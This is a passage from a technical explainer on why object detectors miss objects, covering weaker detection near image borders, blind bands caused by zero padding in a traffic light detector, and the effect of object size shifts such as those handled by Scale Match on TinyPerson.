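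Dividing the image into zones also lowers the scores slightly. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide, and a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and centred 98 pixels from the left side. A detector returns a box of the same size centred at 102 pixels. The IoU is 0.92, which is excellent, but the boundary between the first two zones is at 100 pixels, so the car counts as missed in the outer zone and the detection counts as a false alarm in the next one.

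This probably explains why some detectors score higher on the whole image than in any part of it. In the earlier paper, one detector scored 42.8 in the left half and 44.5 in the right half, but 49.3 overall. Zheng and colleagues take the fact that scores in 96% of the image area are lower than AP as a sign that AP is inflated, but part of the shortfall may come from the boundaries.

However, the boundaries do not explain the low scores at the border. The outer ring has less than half as much internal boundary per unit area as any other zone, so if objects are evenly spread and similar in size, the boundaries should lower its score the least.

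### Scores from the border to the centre

Zheng and colleagues trained GFocal, a detector from 2020, on five datasets and obtained these scores:

| Dataset | AP | Outer ring | Second ring | Third ring | Fourth ring | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 52.2 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Face masks | 71.3 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 | 13.1 |
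| Fruit | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
| Safety helmets | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 3.0 |

Detection scores are 12.7 points lower in the outer ring than at the centre on COCO, and 21.8 points lower on PASCAL VOC. On COCO, nearly half of this difference is between the outer ring and the next one, while the three middle scores are within 2 points of one another.

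The helmet detector's apparent near-perfect balance depends on the shape of the zones. Heads and helmets on building sites are mostly in the upper part of the picture, and each ring combines its upper and lower parts into one score. When Zheng and colleagues divided the image into five horizontal strips instead, the helmet scores from top to bottom were 44.7, 52.8, 49.8, 44.4 and 36.6, and the variance rose from 3.0 to 30.5. The face mask detector scored nearly 70 in the upper three strips but 53.4 in the bottom one. Zones for a fixed camera should therefore match where objects appear in its view.

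### Differences between detector families

Detectors with the same AP can differ in which parts of the image they handle well. Dense detectors, such as GFocal and the YOLO series, make predictions at every position of a grid laid over the image. Sparse detectors, such as DETR, start from a small set of learned candidates and refine them, often with attention, which lets each candidate use information from the whole image. Cascade R-CNN adds further rounds of correction to Faster R-CNN's two-stage design. All scores below are from COCO.

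| Detector and feature network | Family | AP | Outer ring | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 | 26.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Multi-stage | 40.3 | 30.9 | 44.2 | 18.7 |
| GFocal, ResNet-50 | Dense | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Sparse R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 45.0 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| YOLOv5-m | Dense | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 12.9 |
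| Deformable DETR, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 | 23.2 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | Multi-stage | 46.1 | 36.1 | 49.9 | 21.1 |
| GFocal, ResNeXt-101 | Dense | 46.1 | 37.0 | 49.3 | 15.7 |

The sparse detectors have the larger variances. Zheng and colleagues suggest that attention may favour central objects, but say they do not know which part of a detector is responsible. The models also differ in their feature networks and training, so the table cannot be used to identify the cause.

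Detector families differ most in the centre of the image. Among the six models with an AP of 46.1 or 46.2 in the full comparison, central scores span 2.5 points and outer scores only 0.9. YOLOv5-m has the lowest variance, but it scores only 0.2 points higher than Sparse R-CNN in the outer ring. Its scores are more even mainly because it does worse in the centre. Outer scores are therefore more useful than variances for choosing a detector that must find objects near the edge.

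### Are border objects just smaller?

Large objects are easier to detect, and few of them fit near the border. A box centred in the outer ring at the left side, for instance, can be at most a fifth of the image wide. To control for size, Zheng and colleagues repeated the evaluation within narrow ranges of box area for three detectors, one from each family, and averaged the results. The gap between the outer ring and the centre remained above 10 points however narrow they made the ranges.

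Differences in box size therefore can't be the main cause. Truncation still could be, since the frame often cuts off objects at the border. Half a car may fill a box the same size as a whole car farther away, but it gives the detector less to recognise. PASCAL VOC's labels mark truncated objects, so evaluators could repeat the comparison using only whole ones.

### Moving objects to the middle

To test whether position itself matters, Zheng and colleagues cut all 14,976 objects out of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, scaled them to a fixed size and placed them in a 3 by 3 grid on black images of 600 by 600 pixels. GFocal scored lowest in the middle cell, where it should have scored highest if detectors simply worked better in the middle. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an object's absolute position has hardly any influence.

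The grid is a poor test of detection at the very edge of the image. Each cell is 200 pixels wide, so an object in the middle of an outer cell has its centre 100 pixels from the border. The middle object also has eight neighbours, compared with three for a corner object, and crowding could hide a small advantage of the central position. The black surroundings also remove the scene, and with it any effect that depends on what usually appears at the top or bottom of a photograph.

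Wloka and Tsotsos pasted 284 objects into 34 high-resolution photographs at plausible places, such as a bird in the sky. They then moved an 800 by 800 pixel cropping window around each object, which changed the object's distance from the border of the crop but kept the object and its immediate surroundings intact. They ran Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, on these crops.

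For objects 40 pixels long, the share that the model found at all was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower near the border, and the drop was still measurable 75 pixels in. A 75-pixel border band covers 34% of the crop, almost the same share as the outer ring in zone evaluation. The detection rate fell by 7 to 10 points at the extreme edge for objects 64 pixels long, and by less than 2 points even in the corners for objects 144 pixels long.

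Wloka and Tsotsos therefore found that position matters, but mainly for small objects close to the border, which the grid did not test. The two results are compatible if the objects on the grid filled most of their cells. The pasted objects may look slightly artificial, but equally so at every distance from the border.

Szabó and Horváth found a similar effect by another method. They shifted COCO images sideways or vertically until a chosen object touched the border, wrapping whatever left one side around to the other. An unmodified Mask R-CNN performed about 15% worse on the shifted images. Szabó and Horváth also tested image classifiers on a set of 100 images. Zheng and colleagues discount the work for relying on those 100 images, but the detection result comes from COCO images. The shifts leave a visible seam, however, which makes this evidence weaker than that of Wloka and Tsotsos.

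*Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reports that shifting the image by a single pixel affects the AP of both one-stage and two-stage detectors. This general sensitivity to position does not by itself lower scores at the border.

### Do border objects look different?

Zheng and colleagues also grouped the objects on the grid by their position in the original photographs. In all five datasets, objects from the central part of the photographs were easier to detect than objects from the border, wherever they were on the grid.

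This is better evidence than the average over the grid because it shows that the cut-out pictures themselves differ, though not how they differ. An object cut off by the frame is still incomplete when moved to the middle. Border objects are also smaller on average, so scaling everything to a fixed size enlarges them more and makes them blurrier. This brings back the effect of size, which the first experiment had removed.

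Zheng and colleagues also compared the detector's internal features for central and border objects. They took the features for each object in its original image, averaged them over the object's box and computed the mean for each class and size range, separately for a central rectangle with a quarter of the image area and for the rest of the image. In both PASCAL VOC and COCO, the mean features of test objects were closer to those of training objects from the same region than to those from the other region.

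The network therefore represents the two groups differently, even at similar sizes. But its features also depend on the background around an object and, because networks pad the edges with artificial values, on how close the object is to the image edge. The distances between features therefore do not reflect the object's appearance alone.

 Nor is unfamiliarity the whole story, because GFocal also scored lower near the border on the PASCAL VOC images that it had trained on.

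### How much training each zone supplies

During training, a dense detector places many candidate boxes over each image. A rule called label assignment marks a candidate as a positive sample, an example of the object, if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold. Central zones have more objects per unit of area, so they provide more positive samples.

Zheng and colleagues changed this balance by raising the threshold in one part of the image, which reduces the number of positive samples there. The gap widened when fewer samples came from the border and reversed when fewer came from the centre, so that the detector did better at the border. The supply of training samples can therefore create such a gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original gap it caused.

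The earlier paper reports a more extreme version, in which Zheng and colleagues trained GFocal on PASCAL VOC without labels for any object in the left half of the image. They mirrored training images at random, so the detector still learned from objects on both sides of the original photographs, but only when those objects appeared on the right. It scored 28.9 in the left half of the test images and 42.0 in the right. When they mirrored the test images, the scores for the original left and right halves became 42.3 and 28.8.

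Differences between the objects cannot explain this reversal, so a detector can learn to depend on absolute position. But the experiment is harsher than training on a dataset with no objects on the left, because the unlabelled objects apparently remained visible and training would have taught the detector to treat them as background. When Zheng and colleagues allowed each object on the left a single positive sample, the gap shrank from 13.1 points to 1.7. Even a little training in a neglected zone may therefore help a great deal, which is mildly reassuring for datasets like the drone detector's, where 30% of the objects lay outside the narrow central area.

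The experiments suggest that the gap has at least three causes: border objects are harder to recognise, detectors receive less training on them, and being near the edge somewhat lowers accuracy on small objects. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues list blur, occlusion and border effects among the factors they could not separate.

They tried changing how the final part of GFocal pads its inputs, a step that can create blind spots. On COCO, the gap between the central and outer scores narrowed from 12.7 points to 10.8, but only because the central score fell more than the outer score, which fell from 31.1 to 30.4. The rest of the network kept its usual padding, so the test does not rule out padding as a cause.

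### Giving border objects more weight

The proposed remedy, spatial equilibrium learning, increases the influence of border objects during training. It assigns each position (x, y) a weight

α(x, y) = 2 · max(|x − W/2| / W, |y − H/2| / H),

which is 0 at the centre of the image and 1 at the border. Zheng and colleagues use this weight in two ways:

- In spatial equilibrium label assignment, a candidate becomes a positive sample if its IoU with the true box is at least t − γα, where t is the usual threshold and γ sets the strength. With t = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs an IoU of 0.5 at the centre but only 0.3 at the border.
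- In the spatial equilibrium loss, the penalties for wrong classes and boxes are multiplied by 1 + γα, so the same error costs up to 20% more at the border when γ = 0.2.

On PASCAL VOC, the first method raised GFocal's outer score from 34.3 to 37.6 and lowered its central score from 56.1 to 55.4. This narrowed the gap between them from 21.8 to 17.8 points, a reduction of less than a fifth. AP rose slightly, from 52.2 to 52.8. A stronger setting, γ = 0.4, raised the outer score only to 35.0 and reduced AP to 52.0.

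The position-dependent weight matters for the outer score. In the earlier paper, lowering the threshold by the same amount everywhere raised AP as much as the weighted version did, but it reduced the outer score from 31.5 to 31.1, while the weighted version raised it to 33.9.

On COCO the benefit almost disappeared. The outer score rose by only 0.1, from 31.1 to 31.2, while the central score fell by 0.9. The variance dropped from 16.9 to 14.4 mostly because the detector got worse in the middle, so the drop does not indicate better detection near the border. In the outer ring, the fruit detector gained 4.9 points and the helmet detector gained none, but the fruit test set has only 639 images for 11 classes.

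The size of these gains is also uncertain. The two papers report outer scores of 31.5 and 34.3 for what appears to be the same unmodified detector on PASCAL VOC. This 2.8-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.3-point improvement. Repeated training runs would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

An alternative is to shift the objects in the training images, as in the drone project. Szabó and Horváth retrained Mask R-CNN on COCO images shifted so that an object touched the border. It then did about as well on shifted test images as on ordinary ones. Across their detection and classification models, performance on the original images fell by about 4% on average.

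### Newer detectors

All the detectors in the zone evaluation date from 2023 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated it with detectors from 2025 or 2026. The heavier loss may also help newer designs less. It improved DINO, a successor of DETR, by only 0.3 points in the outer ring on PASCAL VOC. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to DETR-like detectors matching each object with a single prediction, which leaves few positive samples to reweight.

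Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that the central bias persists. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) finds that in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, an object contributes less to the model's summary of an image the farther it is from the centre. However, CLIP compresses the whole image into one summary, whereas a detector makes separate predictions for separate objects.

The closest comparison of recent detectors is in *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of 8,706 street images from Gothenburg with pedestrians, cyclists and electric scooters. RF-DETR handled partly visible objects, including those near the image border, better than YOLO11 in the example pictures. The comparison includes no scores by zone, so it does not contradict the weakness of sparse detectors at the border found in 2023. RF-DETR also had the higher overall mAP, 0.726 against 0.687, so it could be better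 near the border and still have just as large a gap between border and centre.

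## A traffic light detector with blind spots

The padding that networks add around an image may contribute to weak detection near the border, and it can also cause misses well inside the picture. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a publicly available traffic light detector that found a small but clearly visible light in one frame from a moving car and missed it completely in the next. The frames differed mainly by a slight vertical shift.

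The detector's blind spot was a horizontal band near the top of the picture. In one road scene, it gave a light inside the band a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the scene was shifted up or down until the light was outside the band, the same detector found it with a high score.

### How zeros spread from the border

A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of the layer below, usually 3 by 3 values. At the border, part of the window extends beyond the image. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros, which keeps the output the same size as the input.

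The effect is easiest to follow in one dimension. Take a row of seven equal values and a filter that averages each value with its two neighbours, with one zero added at each end before every layer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| After one layer | 18 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| After two layers | 15 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 24 | 15 |
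| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The input has no features at all, yet after three layers only the middle value is unchanged.

Trained filters also have negative weights, which can turn this gradual slope into a band. Suppose the third layer has the weights −1, 3 and −2 instead. Applied to the row after two layers, these weights give −3, 3, 3 and 0 at the first four positions. Networks usually set negative values to zero, so of these four positions, only 2 and 3 keep a signal. If a later layer uses this signal as evidence of background, objects there become harder to detect than objects on either side.

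Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, found that about 2% of the filters in three trained image classifiers respond distinctively at the padded border, although the number depends on how strict the criterion is. Another filter, in ResNet-50, responded along the second row of its input, where its 3 by 3 window contains no padding, so it must have received information about the border from an earlier layer. The response disappeared when they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values.

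### Uneven padding

Some layers also shrink their input by moving the window two positions at a time. If the row has eight values plus a zero at each end, a window three values wide fits at four places and never reaches the zero on the right. With nine values, it fits at five places and uses both zeros.

ImageNet classifiers usually take 224-by-224-pixel inputs, which cause this imbalance at all five layers that shrink their input in ResNet and MobileNet, two common families of convolutional network. During training, their filters therefore process zeros much more often at the top and left than at the bottom and right, and some become lopsided. Alsallakh and colleagues show that padding is even throughout these networks if the input's height and width are each one more than a multiple of 32, as in 225 by 225.

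They retrained five classifiers at this size, adding one row and one column of constant values to each image so that it contained no new information. The filters became more symmetric, and each classifier's accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. In the final version of the paper, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) also trained two of the classifiers at 226 by 226. Accuracy did not rise further, so the larger input alone probably does not explain the gain.

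### An empty image and one moving light

In an ordinary road scene, the lines caused by padding are mixed with the features of cars and buildings. Alsallakh and colleagues isolated the lines by giving the traffic light detector an image of all zeros. The first layer's output was uniform, because zero padding around an image of zeros makes no edge. But each filter also adds a constant to its result, so the next layer received non-zero values surrounded by zeros, and a border one pixel wide appeared in its output. The border thickened from layer to layer, and around the eighth layer the lines began to spread inwards.

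The detector is an SSD (single-shot detector), which scores a fixed grid of positions in one pass. For small objects it uses 512 feature maps from the eleventh layer, each with 45 by 80 positions. On the empty image it correctly classified every position as background, but along the band the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic light score was lower, so a real light there had to change the scores more to be detected.

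The empty image shows the disadvantage but not whether it is large enough to hide a light. To test this, the researchers placed a single traffic light at different locations in otherwise plain images and recorded the detector's score for each. The detector failed exactly when the light was inside the band.

*Visual Analytics Exposure Of Image Object Detector Weakness* (Alsallakh, Li and colleagues, 2021), a patent application that Bosch filed in 2019, describes the procedure in more detail. The method moves a picture of an object across a background in steps equal to the picture's width and height, runs the detector at each step, and colours each location by the score. On a blank background, the resulting "detectability map" shows the effect of position alone, while on a street scene it also shows the effect of the surroundings.

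In street scenes, three traffic light detectors often missed lights that the researchers had inserted in front of cars, especially near the headlights and tail lights. Two of the three also missed lights in front of traffic signs. Both had started from networks trained on COCO, and the researchers attribute the misses to COCO's street sign class. But the third started from a network trained on ImageNet, which also has a street sign class, so this does not explain the difference. The test images were unrealistic because the inserted lights had no poles and sometimes appeared in the middle of a car, so the researchers looked for real lights with cars behind them in Cityscapes. The detectors missed these or gave them low scores.

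### Replacing the zeros

Mirrored padding fills the missing places with copies of the values just inside the border. In the numerical example above, the filter would then average 27, 27 and 27 at every position, so the row would stay uniform through any number of layers.

When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the SSD to mirrored padding, the score map became nearly even, and the detector found lights in the band where it had missed them before. They apparently made this map with the original weights, since they describe retraining as a later step. Small periodic variations remained because the SSD scores fixed grid positions. Lights at the right and bottom borders were still hard to detect, which they attribute to uneven padding caused by the input size.

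They then retrained the detector with mirrored padding on the same data:

| IoU required | AP with zeros | AP with mirrored values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24 | 83.20 |
| 0.50 | 49.58 | 57.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.70 | 8.44 |

AP rose by 3.0 points at the most lenient requirement and by 7.4 points at an IoU of 0.50. Finding more lights would be unlikely on its own to raise AP so much more at the stricter requirement, so better-placed boxes probably account for much of the improvement. This fits the empty-image test, in which the lines from the padding also distorted the predicted boxes.

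Alsallakh and colleagues report that padding with zeros can make training and inference up to 50% faster than alternatives such as mirrored padding. They recommend no single method for every task.

Changing the padding does not address every sensitivity to small shifts. A layer that shrinks its input by moving two positions at a time may process different details when the image moves by one pixel, an effect called aliasing. Alsallakh and colleagues note that aliasing can also make an object detectable in one frame and not in the next. It is unlikely to be the main cause here, because changing the padding removed the band without any change to the shrinking layers.

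### Did the detector learn where traffic lights appear?

A detector may also give low scores to lights in parts of the image where lights rarely appeared during training. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) describe a traffic light detector that overfitted to the positions of lights in its training set. They mapped the detector's scores for a single light on a blank image, and the scores were higher where training lights were common.

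The map comes from a different detector, so it is not a rival explanation of the blind band. The survey took it from the Bosch patent, which compares a Faster R-CNN with an SSD, both trained on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset. The Faster R-CNN favoured the training positions and missed lights right beside the border. The SSD detected lights there and scored fairly evenly across the picture, except for a gap near the top. This SSD appears to be the one in *Mind the Pad*, because the architecture, feature network, training data and symptom all match, although neither document says that the model is the same.

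Convolutional networks can learn to use position because padding supplies information about it. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers froze a trained network and trained a small module to predict pixel coordinates from the network's features. The module succeeded at many stages of the network, and zero padding was a major source of the position information.

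Islam and colleagues then tested whether position information survives when a network averages each feature map into a single number. They placed small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from these averages. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the averages, accuracy on 49 cells fell to 21.4%, so the network had been using which feature maps were active to encode position. The network was also right every time with two alternatives to zero padding, one a form of mirroring. Mirrored padding therefore does not guarantee that a network ignores position, at least when training rewards using it.

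These results make the padding swap harder to interpret. If the SSD had learned from its training data to expect no lights in the band, it would probably have used padding to locate the band, so mirrored padding could have removed that expectation too. The empty-image test has the same weakness, because a learned expectation about position would also appear in a picture without a light.

The shape of the score map is better evidence. A detector that relied on training positions should score poorly wherever lights were rare, as the Faster R-CNN did. The SSD scored well both above and below a narrow band. The Bosch inventors also took a real light from the dataset inside this band and found that moving the scene either up or down made the light detectable. Moving the scene up brought the light closer to the top border. Traffic lights in street scenes are also unlikely to leave a narrow empty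 strip with lights on both sides.

Training still played a part. The gap was absent from the general SSD model that developers had fine-tuned to make this detector, and from another SSD for traffic lights. It also disappeared when the inventors used a larger light. They suspected a numerical fault in how the SSD passed on the low-level features it needs to detect small objects. *Mind the Pad* explains more fully that padding creates the lines, while the weights learned in training determine how strongly each line counts for or against a traffic light. If few training lights lay in the band, correcting those weights would have reduced the total training penalty only slightly. Retraining the SSD with zero padding on images in which the lights are evenly spread would test this, but neither document reports such an experiment.

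The detector missed a light from its own dataset, so the blind band is mainly a fault of the model rather than a result of distribution shift. A shift could still make the fault more serious if a differently tilted camera put more lights in the band. A light would usually be in the band only briefly while the car is moving, but it could stay there while the car waits at a junction.

### Why coarse averages miss a narrow band

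In their grid experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that moving objects to the middle of the image did not help detection on average. This result is compatible with a blind band, since their grid tested only nine positions, 200 pixels apart, and a narrow band could lie between them. They also resized every object to the same size, while the traffic light detector's blind band affected only small lights. And they tested a different network, which may have had no blind band.

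Zone precision would also obscure a horizontal blind band. A hypothetical detector might find 90% of lights across a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels, except in a full-width strip 20 pixels high, where it finds none. If the strip is about 100 pixels from the top and lights are evenly spread, recall is 87.5% for the whole picture and 83% in the second of the five rings, where most of the strip lies. The ring's score would look slightly low, but it would not reveal that the detector misses every light in one part of the ring.

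A detectability map can reveal the strip if its steps are small enough. With steps of 40 pixels, for example, the centre of the test light could jump over a 20-pixel strip. The test light also has to be as small as the distant lights the detector must find. Overlapping tiles, like those in the drone system, might help during deployment, because an object in the overlap is less likely to be in a blind spot in both tiles.

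### Transformer-based detectors

Many recent detectors use transformers, which process an image as a collection of patches. A transformer has no information about where each patch came from unless designers add a position code to it. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) reports that DETR's developers found that detection accuracy dropped sharply without these codes. Transformer detectors therefore use absolute position by design. Versions of DETR that take their features from a convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, can also be affected by that network's padding.

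This makes blind spots possible but does not show that they occur. No detectability map seems to have been published for a transformer-based detector from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from models that do other tasks. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) reports that how well Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about images depended on where the relevant content appeared, in largely the same pattern at different image resolutions. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tested recognition with synthetic images that varied only an object's position, not its size or background. The Bosch procedure needs only a detector's scores, so developers could apply it to a transformer such as RF-DETR.

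## Object size in distant people and in cars from another country

The traffic light detector missed only small lights in its blind band, but an object's size also affects detection in the rest of the image. An object's size in pixels depends on its distance, the lens and any resizing of the image before it reaches the detector, while its physical size in metres does not.

An object's width in an image depends on both its physical width and its distance from the camera. By the formula w = f · W / d from the drone example, a car 25% wider than usual looks as wide as an ordinary car that is 20% closer. Physical size matters a great deal if a detector has to report an object's dimensions in metres. It rarely matters much if the detector only draws boxes on images, because cars differ in width by perhaps a quarter while their distances differ by a factor of ten or more.

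### People at sea

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection*, built a dataset called TinyPerson for maritime rescue, where people may be far from the camera. They took 1,610 images from online videos of beaches and open water and drew 72,651 boxes by hand. They define an object's size as the square root of its box area, and its relative size as the square root of the fraction of the image area that the box covers.

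| Dataset | Mean size (pixels) | Standard deviation | Mean relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyPerson | 18.0 | 17.4 | 0.012 |
| CityPersons (street scenes) | 79.8 | 67.5 | 0.055 |
| COCO | 99.5 | 107.5 | 0.190 |

Small objects are hard to detect even without a distribution shift. Yu and colleagues shrank the CityPersons images to a quarter of their width and height, then trained and tested a detector on each version. The miss rate for the same range of people rose from 35.7% to 75.4%. When they enlarged the shrunken images threefold and trained again, the miss rate fell to 45.5%. Enlarging an image cannot restore lost detail, so most of the increase came from the way the detector handles objects only a few pixels in size.

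The same enlargement lowered the miss rate on TinyPerson only from 85.7% to 83.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute this small improvement to the small relative size of the people, which leaves a lot of background that can cause false alarms. Blur from video compression, which they mention elsewhere, may also contribute.

Results on COCO poorly predicted which detector would work at sea. The one-stage detectors FCOS and RetinaNet do better than Faster R-CNN on COCO, but on TinyPerson they scored an AP of 16.9 and 30.8, compared with 43.6 for Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet rose to 41.3 when Yu and colleagues gave it a finer feature map.

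### Matching the sizes in borrowed images

TinyPerson has only 794 training images, so it makes sense to train a detector on a larger dataset first and then continue on TinyPerson. Starting with COCO brought no benefit, however, and Yu and colleagues suspected the difference in object sizes. Their method, Scale Match, resizes the COCO images before the first stage of training:

1. Sort the object sizes in the TinyPerson training set into a histogram with 100 bins. The smallest 1% of objects share one bin and the largest 1% another, so that a few very large objects do not stretch the scale.
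2. For each COCO image, compute the mean size s of its objects.
3. Draw a bin at random, in proportion to the number of objects in it, and then a size ŝ from within that bin.
4. Resize the whole image and its boxes by the factor c = ŝ / s.

Suppose a COCO image of 640 by 480 pixels contains objects of 60, 90 and 150 pixels, with a mean size of 100. If the drawn size is 20 pixels, the image shrinks by a factor of 0.2 to 128 by 96 pixels, and the objects become 12, 18 and 30 pixels. Resizing the whole image keeps the scene intact, but only the mean object size matches the drawn size.

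Because the draws are random, an image with small objects may grow while one with large objects shrinks. A second version, Monotone Scale Match, preserves the order of sizes by mapping each size to the size at the same rank in TinyPerson. For example, a size at the 30th percentile in COCO becomes the 30th-percentile size in TinyPerson.

Yu and colleagues measured AP for people of 2 to 20 pixels at an IoU of 0.50:

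| First stage of training | TinyPerson | Shrunken CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.6 | 19.1 |
| COCO | 43.4 | 20.7 |
| COCO, shorter side resized to 100 pixels | 43.0 | 20.6 |
| COCO with Scale Match | 46.8 | 21.2 |
| COCO with Monotone Scale Match | 47.3 | 21.6 |

The better version gained 3.9 points over ordinary COCO training on TinyPerson, but only 0.8 points on the shrunken CityPersons images. The paper's introduction gives a margin of 5%, which is more than the table supports if the 5% means percentage points.

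Resizing every COCO image to a shorter side of 100 pixels gave almost the same mean object size as TinyPerson but did not improve detection. Yu and colleagues conclude that the whole size distribution has to match. Scaling all COCO sizes to a mean of 18 pixels would also give a standard deviation of about 19, close to TinyPerson's 17.4, so the difference must be in the shape of the distribution. The histogram tests described for the drone dataset would detect it.

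The gain might also come from the variety of scales at which Scale Match presents images, and this variety might help even if the sizes did not follow TinyPerson's histogram. Resizing COCO images by random factors with a similar spread would test this, but Yu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

A follow-up, *SM+* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), matches the sizes of individual objects instead of whole images. This can damage the surrounding scene, so the method also fills in the background. The paper reports a further improvement on TinyPerson.

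### Shifts in recent datasets

Resizing images can also shift object sizes. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that shrinking the images in several drone datasets to 640 by 640 pixels consistently moved objects into smaller size classes. The same resizing would make guns harder to detect in school camera footage, where they already cover few pixels.

Object size can differ even between parts of one dataset. *A2DINOv3* (2026) examines GAIIC2024, a set of aerial images in which the median object fills 0.57% of the image in the training set, 0.54% in the validation set and 0.44% in the test set. The paper calls the drop in the test set severe, although it corresponds to box sides only about 12% shorter than in training. The test images were also taken from higher up and show more densely packed objects. Developers who checked their detector only on the validation images would not have noticed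 the shift.

The survey *Small Object Detection* (2025) reports that the performance gap between small and large objects widens when object sizes differ between training and test data. Newer detectors are also affected. In the COCO experiment by Zlotnikov and colleagues, shrinking an object increased misses by 123% for RF-DETR and 119% for YOLO26.

### Different ways to miss an object

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, trace each missed object to one of five failures inside the detector:

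- No proposed region overlaps the object enough.
- The box correction moves a good region off the object.
- The classifier mistakes the object for background.
- The classifier mistakes it for another class.
- A badly placed box has a higher score than a good one, and the step that removes duplicates deletes the good one.

Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO's validation images. The classifier mistook 58% of the missed objects for background, and another 20% had no suitable proposal. Missing proposals caused only 6% of the misses in RetinaNet, which does not filter its candidate boxes before classifying them.

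In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues tested both COCO-trained detectors on COCO and four other datasets to see how the data affect these failures. In nearly all the datasets, objects without a suitable proposal tended to be small, while objects that the classifier confused with another class tended to be larger. Miller and colleagues suggest that this confusion arises because a large box is more likely to contain parts of other objects, as when chairs and bowls overlap a table.

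Small objects may lack proposals because these detectors start from anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes. If the smallest anchor is 32 pixels square, its IoU with an 18-pixel person inside it is at most 18²/32² = 0.32. The network then has to shrink the anchor considerably to fit the person. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing anchors of about 8 to 60 pixels for TinyPerson.

A detector's miss rate can fall on a new dataset. Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, missed only 11.5% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, far below its miss rate on COCO. It missed 52.7% in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. Those objects are prominent in the image, so small size is unlikely to explain the misses.

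The most common type of failure can also change after deployment. When Faster R-CNN missed an object in images from robots exploring underground, its classifier had mistaken the object for background 83% of the time. Fixing every other type of failure would have removed only 17.5% of the misses, compared with 41.2% on COCO. But the underground detector also had different training data, so the test images alone do not explain the difference.

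### What AP by size shows and hides

AP by size can reveal a weakness that the overall score does not show, as it did for YOLO11-S. But COCO's size classes are based on pixels in the original image, and the detector may receive a much smaller version. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) could not compute AP for small objects because no bird in its 4K frames had an area below 32 × 32 pixels, even though the birds looked tiny. A bird 60 pixels wide in a frame of 3,840 pixels counts as medium-sized, but if the detector shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the bird becomes 10 pixels wide.

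The paper therefore also grouped birds by their size relative to the image. YOLO-World, which was not trained on these birds, had an AP of 0.11 in the smaller group and 0.21 in the larger one. Detectors trained further on the birds did about equally well in both groups.

The size classes are also broad. COCO would count all people of 2 to 20 pixels as small, but on TinyPerson, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 29.2 for those of 2 to 8 pixels and 53.5 for those of 12 to 20 pixels. AP depends on the required IoU too. Over the whole range of 2 to 20 pixels, it was 64.1 at an IoU of 0.25, 43.6 at 0.50 and 5.4 at 0.75. A rescue team needs to know where a person is more than the exact height of the box, so the score at 0.25 may be the most relevant.

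AP also doesn't show how a detector performs at the single confidence threshold an operator chooses. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. One of them, GroundingDINO, had an AP of 0.43 for small objects and 0.70 for large ones. They compute AP by size differently from COCO, so these values are not comparable with COCO scores. The detector found half of the small objects at a threshold of 0.129 and half of the large ones at 0.476. At a common threshold of 0.3, it would find fewer than 30% of the small objects and more than 70% of the large ones.

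Using a separate threshold for each object size does not solve the problem. The best threshold for small objects raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.001, because a lower threshold also lets in more false alarms.

Lowering the confidence threshold may help even less for detectors with fixed classes, because shrinking an object, like changing its background, mostly removes candidate boxes rather than lowering their confidence. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, shrinking objects reduced the share with a well-placed box by 7.7% on average and by 12.6% among small objects, but reduced the confidence of the remaining boxes by only 1.2%.

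### German and American cars

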